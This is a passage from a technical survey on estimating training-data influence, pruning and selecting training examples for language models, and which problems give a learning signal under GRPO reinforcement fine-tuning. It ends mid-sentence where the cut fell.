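A second method does without the Hessian and follows the training run itself. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, called it TracIn. Suppose that each step uses a single training example. The step changes the loss on a test example, and TracIn credits the change to the training example used. Added over the whole run, the credits equal the total fall in the test loss exactly. When steps are small, each credit is about the step size times the product of two gradients, so an example's score is

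sum of η × ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z_test, θ)

over all the steps that used z, with θ as it stood at each step. In a batch, each example gets credit for its own part of the average. Developers do not usually save the parameters at every step, so in practice the sum runs over a few saved checkpoints.

Influence functions estimate what would change if an example were missing, which helps show whether the example is necessary. TracIn divides the progress of the actual training run among the examples and so helps show whether one was dominant. Garima and colleagues prefer TracIn for data with near-copies, because each copy gets its share of the credit even though deleting it alone would change almost nothing.

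The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients shrink as the model learns. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full sum than scores from the last checkpoint. An example that the model learned from early in training may have almost no gradient by the end, so influence functions, which are normally computed only on the finished model, would give it a low score.

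### When long gradients crowd out the rest

Both formulas multiply by the training example's gradient, so an example with a very large gradient can score high for many unrelated behaviours. Garima and colleagues encountered this problem in a text classifier. Training examples that the model misclassified had strong measured influence, for or against, on many different test examples. They filtered these examples out to see a clearer pattern.

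In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this measured influence is genuine. They scored all 365 million passages in the training data of a language model with 8 billion parameters, looking for those behind its answers to factual questions. When they multiplied gradients without adjusting the gradients' lengths, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages. They then scaled every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counted. To compare the methods, they trained the finished model for one more step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose. The average rise was 0.04 percentage points for the unscaled scores and 1.95 for the scaled ones. Their full method, TrackStar, which also corrects for curvature, reached 2.11.

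The length of an example's gradient was evidently a poor indicator of whether that example had taught the model a particular fact. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, also divides its influence scores by the length of the training gradient, so that sentences with long gradients do not dominate.

Scaling, however, favours very short texts, in which a single relevant word makes up much of the gradient. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that 22 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten for factual questions were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. Scaled scores are good for finding relevant documents but unsuitable for measuring concentration. An example can dominate because its gradient is long or because the gradient points in the right direction, and scaled scores leave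 out length. A top 1 percent share calculated from them would therefore be a poor measure of how unequal the examples' actual effects were.

### Fitting the calculation to a large model

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the matrix is far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used an iterative method that avoids forming the full Hessian, but it can take thousands of steps for each test example, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

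Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It treats each layer of the network separately and ignores curvature between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. The layer's curvature table then splits into two much smaller ones, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full table would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have a million each. Inverting the small tables is enough to invert the large one. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions from these tables but remeasures the curvature along each one.

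The researchers need to fit EK-FAC only once per model, and each new question then takes little more than matrix multiplications. In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

Computing the training data's gradients for the entire pretraining set would still take as much compute as pretraining, and would have to be repeated for every question. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the gradients of many questions to fit them in memory together, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They also searched only part of the data, typically about 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, and considered only the parameters in the layers that process each token separately.

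### The first large measurement

Grosse and colleagues used these methods to study four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, such as a famous quotation, a simple fact, a piece of code, or an AI assistant's reply to the news that it would be shut down. The influence of a training sequence was the estimated change in the completion's log probability from adding one more copy of that sequence to the training set.

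The largest influences were very unequal. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers looked at the 500 most influential of more than 5 million sequences, and for most queries these followed a power law. This means that each time the influence threshold doubles, the number of sequences above it falls by the same factor. If 400 sequences had an influence above 0.01 and 100 were above 0.02, about 25 would be above 0.04. The number falls much more slowly than in a bell curve, so searching more sequences keeps turning up some far above the rest. For three queries, including the one about shutting down, the fitted tail was so heavy that its standard deviation was infinite.

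The top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model, but Grosse and colleagues suspected that this share understated the concentration. Many sequences may raise or lower the completion's probability more or less at random, and their effects largely cancel. Counting only positive influence leaves out the decreases that would offset the increases, which inflates the total and shrinks the top 1 percent's share.

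Yet they also concluded that typical outputs did not come from a handful of sequences. An influence of 1 would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 would raise it by about 11 percent. In the eight queries whose tails they plotted, influences above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A completion of several sentences contains far more information than an influence of that size would supply. Suppose that learning to produce a 40-token completion means raising the log probability of each token by 3, or 120 in total. A sequence with an influence of 0.5 would supply less than half a percent of this.

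These findings are compatible because influence can be very unequal and still come from more documents than anyone could read. One percent of 5 million sequences is 50,000, so even if they account for half of the positive influence, each contributes on average only 0.001 percent of it. If each of those sequences had 100 times the weight of each of the others, as in the earlier table, the effective number would be about 196,000.

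*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) again found that influence followed a power law, in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For example, the top 5 percent of documents held 20 percent of the positive influence. In the larger model, the top documents held a larger share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, but their influence was smaller in absolute terms.

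The absence of large influences is weaker evidence against memorisation than it may seem. Grosse and colleagues tested the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, which the model could complete. The most influential sequence contained the whole line, yet its influence was only 0.009. For a passage from the Gettysburg Address, the top sequence reached 0.452. In both cases the top 100 sequences all contained nearly identical passages. Since one more near-copy adds little, we would expect each copy of a memorised text to have a small influence. The better evidence that ordinary replies were not copied is that, when the researchers examined the top sequences, they found no clear case outside the famous quotations of a reply that reproduced a sentence or the argument of a paragraph.

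### Influence over the course of pretraining

All these measurements describe a finished model. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, followed influence through 18 pretraining runs of the Pythia family, open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints each. Their measure needs no test question. It scores an example by how much its gradient step brings the parameters closer to where the run eventually ended:

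contribution = (squared distance to the final parameters before the step) − (squared distance after it)

The score is negative if the step leads away from the endpoint.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Until about step 70,000, at most around 1 percent of the sampled sequences had negative scores, but by the end 8 to 10 percent did. The kind of text that contributed most also changed, from literature early in the run to science and technology later. These shifts were broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds, except in one run that was already known to have gone wrong. Changing the order of the data altered the pattern somewhat more than changing the initial weights.

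Nishida and colleagues also sorted the sampled texts into fifths by how hard they were for a trained model to predict. In the middle of the run, the hardest fifth supplied about 25 percent of the contribution and the easiest about 15 percent, compared with 20 percent if the shares were equal. This looks far more even than Grosse and colleagues' results, but the two are hard to compare. Averages over fifths would hide a few dominant sequences. The researchers also shifted and rescaled the scores within each interval to make them all positive, and adding a constant to every score brings the shares closer together. Most importantly, the scores measure distance between parameters rather than behaviour. A sequence could move the parameters a long way without affecting a given answer, or change that answer while barely moving them. When the researchers scored the same data with a version of TracIn,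 using the loss on particular subjects as the target, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear.

The result does suggest that which text dominates may depend on the stage of training. If the same kind of text pulls the model towards its endpoint at one stage and away from it at another, a score from the final checkpoint cannot describe that text's influence over the whole run.

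### Checking the scores against retraining

Most of the evidence for concentration in large models rests on estimates that nobody has checked by retraining those models. Grosse and colleagues found retraining impractical, and they also argued that it is the wrong comparison. A large network has many equally good solutions, and its training stops before reaching any of them, so "the minimum without this example" is not well defined. Influence functions come closer to estimating how the finished model's parameters would change if one increased the weight of an example while penalising large departures from the current parameters and outputs. When the researchers solved this problem directly, the solution agreed better with EK-FAC than with a plain product of gradients.

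Such a test cannot detect the effects of larger changes. A small adjustment to the finished model would probably not reveal that an example helped form an internal mechanism early in training. It also would not reveal whether other examples would have taught the model the same thing if that one had been missing. The figure of 12 to 52 percent is therefore a share of local influence, and a model retrained without the top 1 percent of examples might still learn the same behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering language models' training data, which is consistent with Rosser and Lee's failed deletions.

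Random variation between runs can hide the effect of deleting a single example. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed every sentence that contained a certain grammatical construction or both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without those sentences. For the test items that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained that construction or fact.

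How often the top-ranked sentences were directly relevant varied a great deal. In the largest model trained on general text, up to 86 percent of them had the right construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30 percent did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the best figure was 35 percent. K-FAC, a version of the method without the eigenvalue correction, was the most consistent, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 percent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Chang and colleagues had similarly found that some of the most influential passages only made an answer such as "English" more likely in general.

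Part of the reason may be that the models needed the explicit statements less than one would expect. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. The retrained model still got about 400 of them right without the sentences that named both halves of each fact, and without many that named only one.

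## Choosing a small training set: data pruning and example selection

If a small part of the data does most of the work, a developer could look for that part first and train on nothing else. This adds a second optimization problem on top of training. From a pool of N examples, the developer wants the subset S of size B that minimises

L(θ_S)

where θ_S stands for the parameters that training on S produces, and L for the loss on the task of interest. An exact solution would take one training run for every possible subset, and even a pool of 100 examples has about 17 trillion subsets of size 10. Most methods therefore score each example separately, keep the B examples with the highest scores, and train on those. This shortcut ignores any overlap between examples.

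Data pruning is meant to shrink a dataset without losing accuracy on the same kind of data, usually by scoring examples on how hard they are. Targeted selection is used to find data that would teach one particular task, and the scores usually measure how closely each example resembles that task.

### Scoring examples by difficulty

In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) proposed two scores for training examples, each averaged over ten training runs with different starting weights. The first, GraNd, is the length of the example's gradient. They proved that if an example is left out of a gradient step, the rate at which the loss on any other example falls changes by at most a constant times this length. An example with a short gradient can therefore have only a small effect on that step, but a long gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, as with opposing outliers.

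The second score, EL2N, is the length of the error vector p − y, without the Jacobian. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.37 when the first class is correct and 1.16 when the third is. EL2N scores were useful after a few epochs of training. A network trained on the higher-scoring half of CIFAR-10 was slightly more accurate than one trained on all of it. Scores from one type of network also worked for choosing training data for another type, so difficulty seems to be partly a property of the dataset.

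Counting how often a network forgets each example requires a longer training run. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, recorded a forgetting event whenever a network misclassified a training example that it had previously classified correctly. Networks forgot some examples repeatedly and others never, and Toneva and colleagues could drop many of the examples without losing accuracy.

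A fourth score needs no labels. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, used a pretrained network to turn each image into a vector, grouped the vectors into clusters, and scored each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, or prototype. Images close to a prototype tend to look alike, while the most distant ones are unusual. All four scores tend to be high for examples that are unusual or hard to learn.

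### When hard examples help

Sorscher and colleagues also worked out when keeping the hard examples helps. In their theory, a linear classifier learns from labels assigned by another linear classifier, the teacher, and an example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's boundary. Keeping the hard examples worked better than keeping random ones when there were many examples per parameter. With few examples per parameter, it did worse than random, and keeping the easy ones was best. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, and hard ones determine its details, much as support vectors do. If there is too little data to find the boundary's rough position, a model trained on the hard examples overfits.

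A classifier's error normally falls only in inverse proportion to the number of training examples chosen at random, because each new one adds less information than the last. In theory, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the developer keeps only the hardest ones, as an ever smaller fraction of an ever larger pool. This requires accurate difficulty scores. If the scoring model's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

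In practice the savings were smaller. The switch from easy to hard examples did appear in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, most of the scores that Sorscher and colleagues tested did poorly, and even the best needed about 80 percent of the data to match training on all of it. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when 30 percent of the data or less is kept. A network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, however, needed only 10 percent of CIFAR-10 to match the result of fine-tuning on all of it.

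Later theory supported the rule and added a condition. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that, among rules that either keep or discard each example, the best one when data are plentiful is a slight modification of keeping the hard examples, and the best one when data are scarce is keeping the easy ones. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, also varied the quality of the labels. In their simulations, discarding data reduced the error only when examples were plentiful and the labels were good. With few examples or poor labels, using all the data was best. They found a similar switch on ImageNet with labels from another network. Keeping easy images worked better when the labelling network had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

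Difficulty scores carried over only partly to language tasks. In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) fine-tuned a small pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Without careful tuning, most of the five scores they tried did no better than random pruning. The exception was a score that measures how much an example's gradients vary during training. Removing the 45 percent of examples with the lowest scores on this measure reduced accuracy only from 85.5 to 85.0 percent.

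### Choosing examples for a target task

Targeted selection starts from a handful of examples of the desired task. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) first trains the model briefly on a random 5 percent of the candidate pool. For each candidate, it then computes the step that Adam would take on that example alone and compresses it to 8,192 numbers. The candidate's score is the cosine similarity between this step and the average gradient of the target examples, summed over four checkpoints. Skipping the warm-up training lowered the average test score from 49.3 to 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 from random data.

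LESS is essentially TracIn adapted to Adam, except that the cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors. This normalization is necessary because LESS averages the gradient over the tokens of a response. Different tokens' gradients partly cancel, and they cancel more in a long response. If they were independent and had no common direction, a response of 1,000 tokens would have a gradient only a tenth as long as that of a response of 10 tokens. A plain product of gradients would therefore favour short responses. (Chang and colleagues had the opposite problem, with long passages at the top of the ranking.)

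Xia and colleagues tested selection with and without normalization on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Without normalization, the selected examples averaged 19 tokens, compared with 105 for random ones, and the model trained on them scored 37.4, below the 38.9 it reached with random data. With normalization, the selected examples averaged 101 tokens and the model scored 41.5.

The full pool held about 270,000 examples. Across three models and three tests, training on the 5 percent that LESS chose always gave higher scores than training on a random 5 percent, and in five of the nine cases it also gave higher scores than training on the whole pool. In at least one of those five, however, both sets lowered the model's score, and the selected data only lowered it less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral-7B scored 62.4 with no fine-tuning, 61.8 after training on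 the selected data, and 60.4 after training on everything.

Xia and colleagues had nine target examples from TydiQA, a question-answering test, one for each of its nine languages. Training Llama-2-7B on these nine examples alone raised its score from 46.4 to 52.8, roughly as much as training on about 13,000 random examples did. But the same nine examples lowered the scores of the two stronger models.

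### Random selection is hard to beat

Developers of instruction-tuned models often choose among millions of examples, and many selection methods perform poorly at that scale. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million for seven tests at once. Only two of six methods beat a random sample balanced across data sources, which gave an average score of 47.5. The best method, RDS+, compares the model's internal representations of candidates and target examples instead of their gradients. It scored 50.9, about the same as training on the whole pool. Keeping the examples with the highest loss, the simplest difficulty score, gave only 36.6. The researchers did not run LESS on the full pool because it required too much compute.

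*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reported that, on two datasets with millions of examples, almost no method that relied on the model's own scores clearly beat random selection. Even a method that beats random selection may not improve results enough to justify the extra computation. When Ivison and colleagues included the computation for scoring the pool of candidate examples, the selection method RDS+ was worthwhile only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more.

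In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested LESS on smaller selections. They ranked candidates by LESS's measure of similarity to the target examples, divided them into tenths, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each tenth. The closest tenth gave the lowest loss on the target examples in all five tasks, as LESS's formula predicts. However, the closest examples according to an ordinary text-similarity model gave better accuracy on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

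The advantage of LESS over random data also tended to shrink as the selection grew from 500 to 10,000 examples. This may be partly because random data already moves a model in much the same direction as selected data. *LESSER* (2026) found a median cosine similarity of 0.81 between the gradients of two random batches of 128 examples.

### A thousand examples

Fine-tuning produced the most striking results for small training sets. LIMA (2023) used 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and responses. According to Ivison and colleagues, it showed that people could prefer a model trained on so few examples to models trained on noisier datasets ten times larger.

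LIMO and s1 applied the same idea to mathematical reasoning in 2025. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions written by strong reasoning models. For LIMO, the researchers sampled solutions to 2,125 problems from three models and kept the best solution to each. They then ranked the problem-solution pairs and trained on the top 800, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The s1 team chose 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000.

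Dohmatob and colleagues collected results for the same base model from several papers. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Number of training examples | All AIME 2024 questions | Hardest AIME questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 56.7 | 28.4 |
| 10,000 | not given | 52.1 |
| 59,000 | 53.3 | not given |
| 114,000 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
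| 1 million | not given | 64.9 |

On the whole test, training on the 1,000 s1 examples scored slightly higher than training on the 59,000 they came from, at 56.7 versus 53.3 percent. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, however, so that difference is a single question. The s1 team also controlled how long the model reasoned at test time, so its score does not depend on the data alone. It is safer to conclude that 1,000 examples were roughly enough for the average score. In the second column, which comes from a different study with a different set of 1,000 examples, that number was clearly not enough for the hardest questions. The source of the data also mattered there, since 114,000 examples from one collection did worse than 10,000 from elsewhere.

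LIMO's developers argued that the base model already had the ability. As *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) summarizes it, a few examples can bring out complex reasoning if the model learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining. The base model could answer almost none of the hardest questions, and these needed much more data, which fits this explanation. So does the contrast between pretrained image networks and those trained from scratch.

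Dohmatob and colleagues propose that the base model acts as a good source of labels for most AIME questions but a poor one for the hardest. Their theory therefore predicts that a small, hard training set is best for most questions and a large one is best for the hardest. The comparison is loose because other models wrote the solutions in LIMO and s1.

"A thousand examples" also understates how much training the model received. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an average length of 7,126 tokens for the 817 examples in one version of LIMO, or 5.8 million tokens in total. About 13,500 random examples from Xia and colleagues' pool, at 105 tokens each, would total only 1.4 million.

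Later comparisons suggest that careful selection was not essential. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that 1,000 random examples from its own pool of reasoning solutions gave better results than LIMO and about the same as s1. Other examples could therefore replace the chosen thousand, as with the single problem that Wang and colleagues used. A strong teacher model had written the solutions in the pool, so the quality of the pool may have mattered more than the choice within it. Selection still helped somewhat, since the best set of 10,000, made up of questions on which different models disagreed, beat a random one. But *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) found that LIMO's advantage over lower-quality data shrank as the models became more capable.

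### Mislabelled examples and rare ones

A score that rises with error will also be high for mislabelled data. Paul and colleagues tested this by sorting CIFAR-10 by EL2N score and training on 40 percent of the images, starting at different points in the ranking. Accuracy improved as they moved towards harder images, but the best selection left out the 500 or so with the highest scores, about 1 percent of the dataset. When they gave 10 percent of the images random labels, the best selection left out more of the highest-scoring images.

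However, removing the hardest examples does not reliably remove wrong labels. Anand and colleagues randomised up to 30 percent of the labels in their sentence data, then removed the 5 to 10 percent of examples that a version of TracIn ranked hardest. Accuracy rose slightly, but at the highest noise level the hard examples were no more likely to be mislabelled than randomly selected ones.

Some examples are hard because they are rare, and removing them can reduce accuracy. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a model must sometimes memorise such examples to achieve good accuracy. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, and the population it is drawn from contains 2,000 small groups that each make up one in 10,000 cases. Together the groups account for 20 percent of the test data. About 37 percent of them, or 740 groups, will appear exactly once in the training set. If nothing else in the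 data helps with these 740 groups, the model can get them right only by memorising their single examples, which affects 7.4 percentage points of test accuracy. Each example is necessary for its own group but adds only 0.01 points to average accuracy.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang then looked for this effect in image datasets. Their memorization score measures how much including an example in the training set raises the probability that the model labels it correctly. Paul and colleagues report that networks trained without the high-scoring examples were less accurate. Sorscher and colleagues later found that the memorization score was one of the best for pruning ImageNet, though it required a lot of computation.

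It is less clear whether scores that take less compute identify the same examples. Sorscher and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.7 between memorization and EL2N on ImageNet, whereas Paul and colleagues found no correlation between the two on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

Selecting only hard examples can also remove whole groups from the training set. When Paul and colleagues pruned very heavily, accuracy dropped sharply, and they suspected that some sizeable groups in the test data no longer had any training examples. On ImageNet, pruning with any of the scores that Sorscher and colleagues tried made the classes more unequal in size, which hurt accuracy until they partly rebalanced the classes.

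### Near-copies, and sets that suit one model or test

Scoring examples one at a time gives near-copies almost equal scores, so they can fill the top of the ranking together. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS would count two identical examples as twice as useful as one. When the target task is varied, the selected examples can also neglect parts of it. Nayak and colleagues found that keeping the candidates with the highest similarity to any target example consistently did worse than other ways of using the same LESS scores, possibly because it served only some of the target examples.

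A training set that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Xia and colleagues used models from the Pythia family to select data for Llama-2-7B, which then scored between 48.7 and 53.0 on TydiQA, compared with 52.7 after training on randomly selected data. However, data selected using Llama-2-7B worked well for Mistral-7B.

Selection can also overfit to a benchmark. In one of Ivison and colleagues' experiments, RDS+ chose 939,000 examples for their similarity to questions from Arena Hard, a test of chat ability. Llama 3.1 8B trained on these examples scored 84.5 on another chat test, 12 points higher than with balanced random data. But its score on TydiQA was 19 points lower, and its average over seven tests fell from 74.7 to 67.3. The same target questions had worked well with an older model and data pool.

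### Making selection less narrow

Developers can avoid some of these failures with round-robin selection, which cycles through the target examples and adds the most similar remaining candidate for each until the set is full. Nayak and colleagues found that this generally worked best for small selections, while two other methods tended to do better for larger ones. One gives less weight to candidates in crowded regions, which reduces the effect of near-copies, and the other matches the selected set as a whole to the target examples. These patterns did not hold consistently when the researchers switched to a different pool of candidates.

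Balancing the sources of the data is simpler, and its effect also depends on the pool. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples at random from a pool drawn mostly from two sources, taking equal numbers from each source where possible raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.5. With a newer pool and a newer model, balancing raised the average only from 74.6 to 74.7. If there are no source labels, a developer can cluster the candidates by their gradients and sample less often from large clusters, a method that *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) uses as a baseline.

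Another option is to mix in random examples. If half of the selected set is random, a group that makes up 1 percent of the pool will make up at least about half a percent of the set, even if its examples all score low. Sampling examples with a probability that rises with their score has a similar effect, because low-scoring examples can still be selected. Anand and colleagues sampled a Japanese voice assistant's training data this way and removed roughly half of it without a statistically significant increase in errors.

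Finally, a developer can rescore the data as the model learns. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes a method called GREATS that chooses examples during training. It estimates how much each candidate would add to the examples already selected, so a near-copy of one of them should add little. The survey also reports that a method with repeated scoring consistently beat LESS on general benchmarks. That method also corrected a bias related to example length, so repeated scoring may not explain all of the improvement.

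## Which problems drive learning in reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the model's own answers to the same problem. Many problems therefore have no gradient, because the model always solves them or never does. In supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, every example has some gradient unless the model already predicts it perfectly. The problems that drive learning under GRPO thus depend on the model's current ability and change during training.

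### One step of GRPO

For each problem in the batch, the model samples a group of k rollouts, each with a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout did than its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Leaving aside some details, the parameters then move in the direction

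A₁ × ∇log π(o₁) + … + A_k × ∇log π(o_k)

where π(o) is the probability that the model assigns to rollout o. A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. GRPO then sets all the advantages to zero, so the group has no policy gradient (*ExTra*, 2026). The same happens if all eight are wrong.

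Some versions of GRPO penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty, called the KL term, still acts on uniform groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 maths problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 rollouts. The KL term dominated the updates, so these problems mainly limited how far the model could drift.

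### Which problems give a mixed group

If the model solves a problem with probability p and the rollouts are independent, all k are correct with probability p^k and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group, k = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% |
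| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

With eight rollouts, most groups are uniform when p is below about 8 percent or above 92 percent. The formula requires each problem's own success rate, because the average over a dataset can be misleading. If half the problems have a success rate of 1 percent and the other half 99 percent, the average is 50 percent, but only 8 percent of the groups are mixed.

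Groups of rollouts that include both successes and failures differ less from one another in how much they can contribute to training. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the length of a problem's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, which is largest when half of the rollouts succeed. With one success in eight, this limit is still 66 percent of its maximum. In any one step, then, problems divide roughly into those that count fully and those that don't count at all because their rollouts all received the same reward.

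As the model improves, its success rate on a hard problem may rise from 1 percent to 50 percent and then to 99 percent. The problem's chance of giving a mixed group then rises from 8 percent to 99 percent and falls back to 8 percent. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a natural curriculum because training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The set of useful problems shifts as the model improves, and it also shrinks if the dataset has too few harder problems to replace the solved ones.

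### How many problems still have a signal

The set of useful problems often shrinks during training. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed that the number of problems with only correct rollouts kept rising, which left fewer and fewer useful problems in each batch. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per group. Groups were uniform in 53.6 percent of steps early in training and 61.8 percent late. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a sharper fall in the share of mixed groups after a certain number of steps, probably because the model had already learned many of the problems.

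Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller share in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. When they trained models to call external tools, only about 20 percent of the problems gave a signal, even though they had removed problems that were too easy or too hard from at least one of their two datasets before training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85 percent of groups had no gradient at the worst point of one run.

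If 20 percent of a batch of 512 problems have mixed groups, about 100 problems determine the step. These problems can change from one pass through the data to the next. A problem with a success rate of 1 percent has an 8 percent chance of contributing on one pass, but about a 55 percent chance of contributing at least once in ten passes, even if the model gets no better at it.

Groups with no correct rollout may hurt training more than groups where every rollout is correct. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of groups with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. However, a weaker model also fails on more problems, so the correlation does not show that the missing signal caused the poor performance.

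### Weight inside a group

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the correct rollouts together have exactly as much weight as the wrong ones. When there is only one correct rollout, it holds half of the total by itself. Applying the effective number of examples to the absolute advantages of eight rollouts gives:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Effective number |
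|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.5 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.5 |

A lone success has seven times the weight of each failure. This helps the model learn from a rare correct answer to a hard problem, but if that answer was a lucky guess, GRPO reinforces it just as strongly.

GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including tokens in steps that did not affect the result. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge each reasoning step in answers to 500 problems. In wrong answers, 51.5 percent of the steps were correct, and GRPO made them less probable. In correct answers, 6.6 percent of the steps were wrong, and GRPO made them more probable.

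Rollout length can add to the imbalance. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout first, so long and short rollouts count equally. *DAPO* instead averages over all the tokens in the group, which gives a 10,000-token rollout ten times the weight of a 1,000-token rollout with the same advantage. A lone success much longer than the failures would then have well over half of the weight.

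### Failed rollouts that clipping does not limit

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several gradient steps on the same rollouts. After the first step, the probability of each token has changed since the model sampled it. GRPO multiplies the token's advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one and clips the result to prevent large changes, typically when the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

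Clipping works in only one direction for each kind of rollout. Tokens in a correct rollout lose their gradient once their probability exceeds 1.2 times what it was when the rollout was sampled, and tokens in a wrong rollout lose theirs once it falls below 0.8 times that value. But if updates on other rollouts make a token in a wrong rollout more probable, its weight in the gradient grows in proportion, with no upper limit. A token that becomes three times as probable gets three times the weight. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewards as Labels* that a few failed rollouts can dominate a group's gradient in this way.

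Their measurements suggest that this is rare. Only 0.34 percent of the tokens in failed rollouts had ratios above 1.2, and their average weight was 1.36, compared with 1.00 for typical tokens. Together they held about half a percent of the weight that the ratios assign to failed rollouts. These averages could hide a few groups with a large effect. Even so, the ordinary advantage formula concentrates the weight far more. When only one of eight rollouts fails, the formula gives it half of the group's weight before any probabilities have changed.

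Zhai and colleagues replaced GRPO's objective with a classification loss called REAL. It treats each reward as a label and scores each rollout by s, the average change in the log probability of its tokens since sampling. For a failed rollout, the weight is

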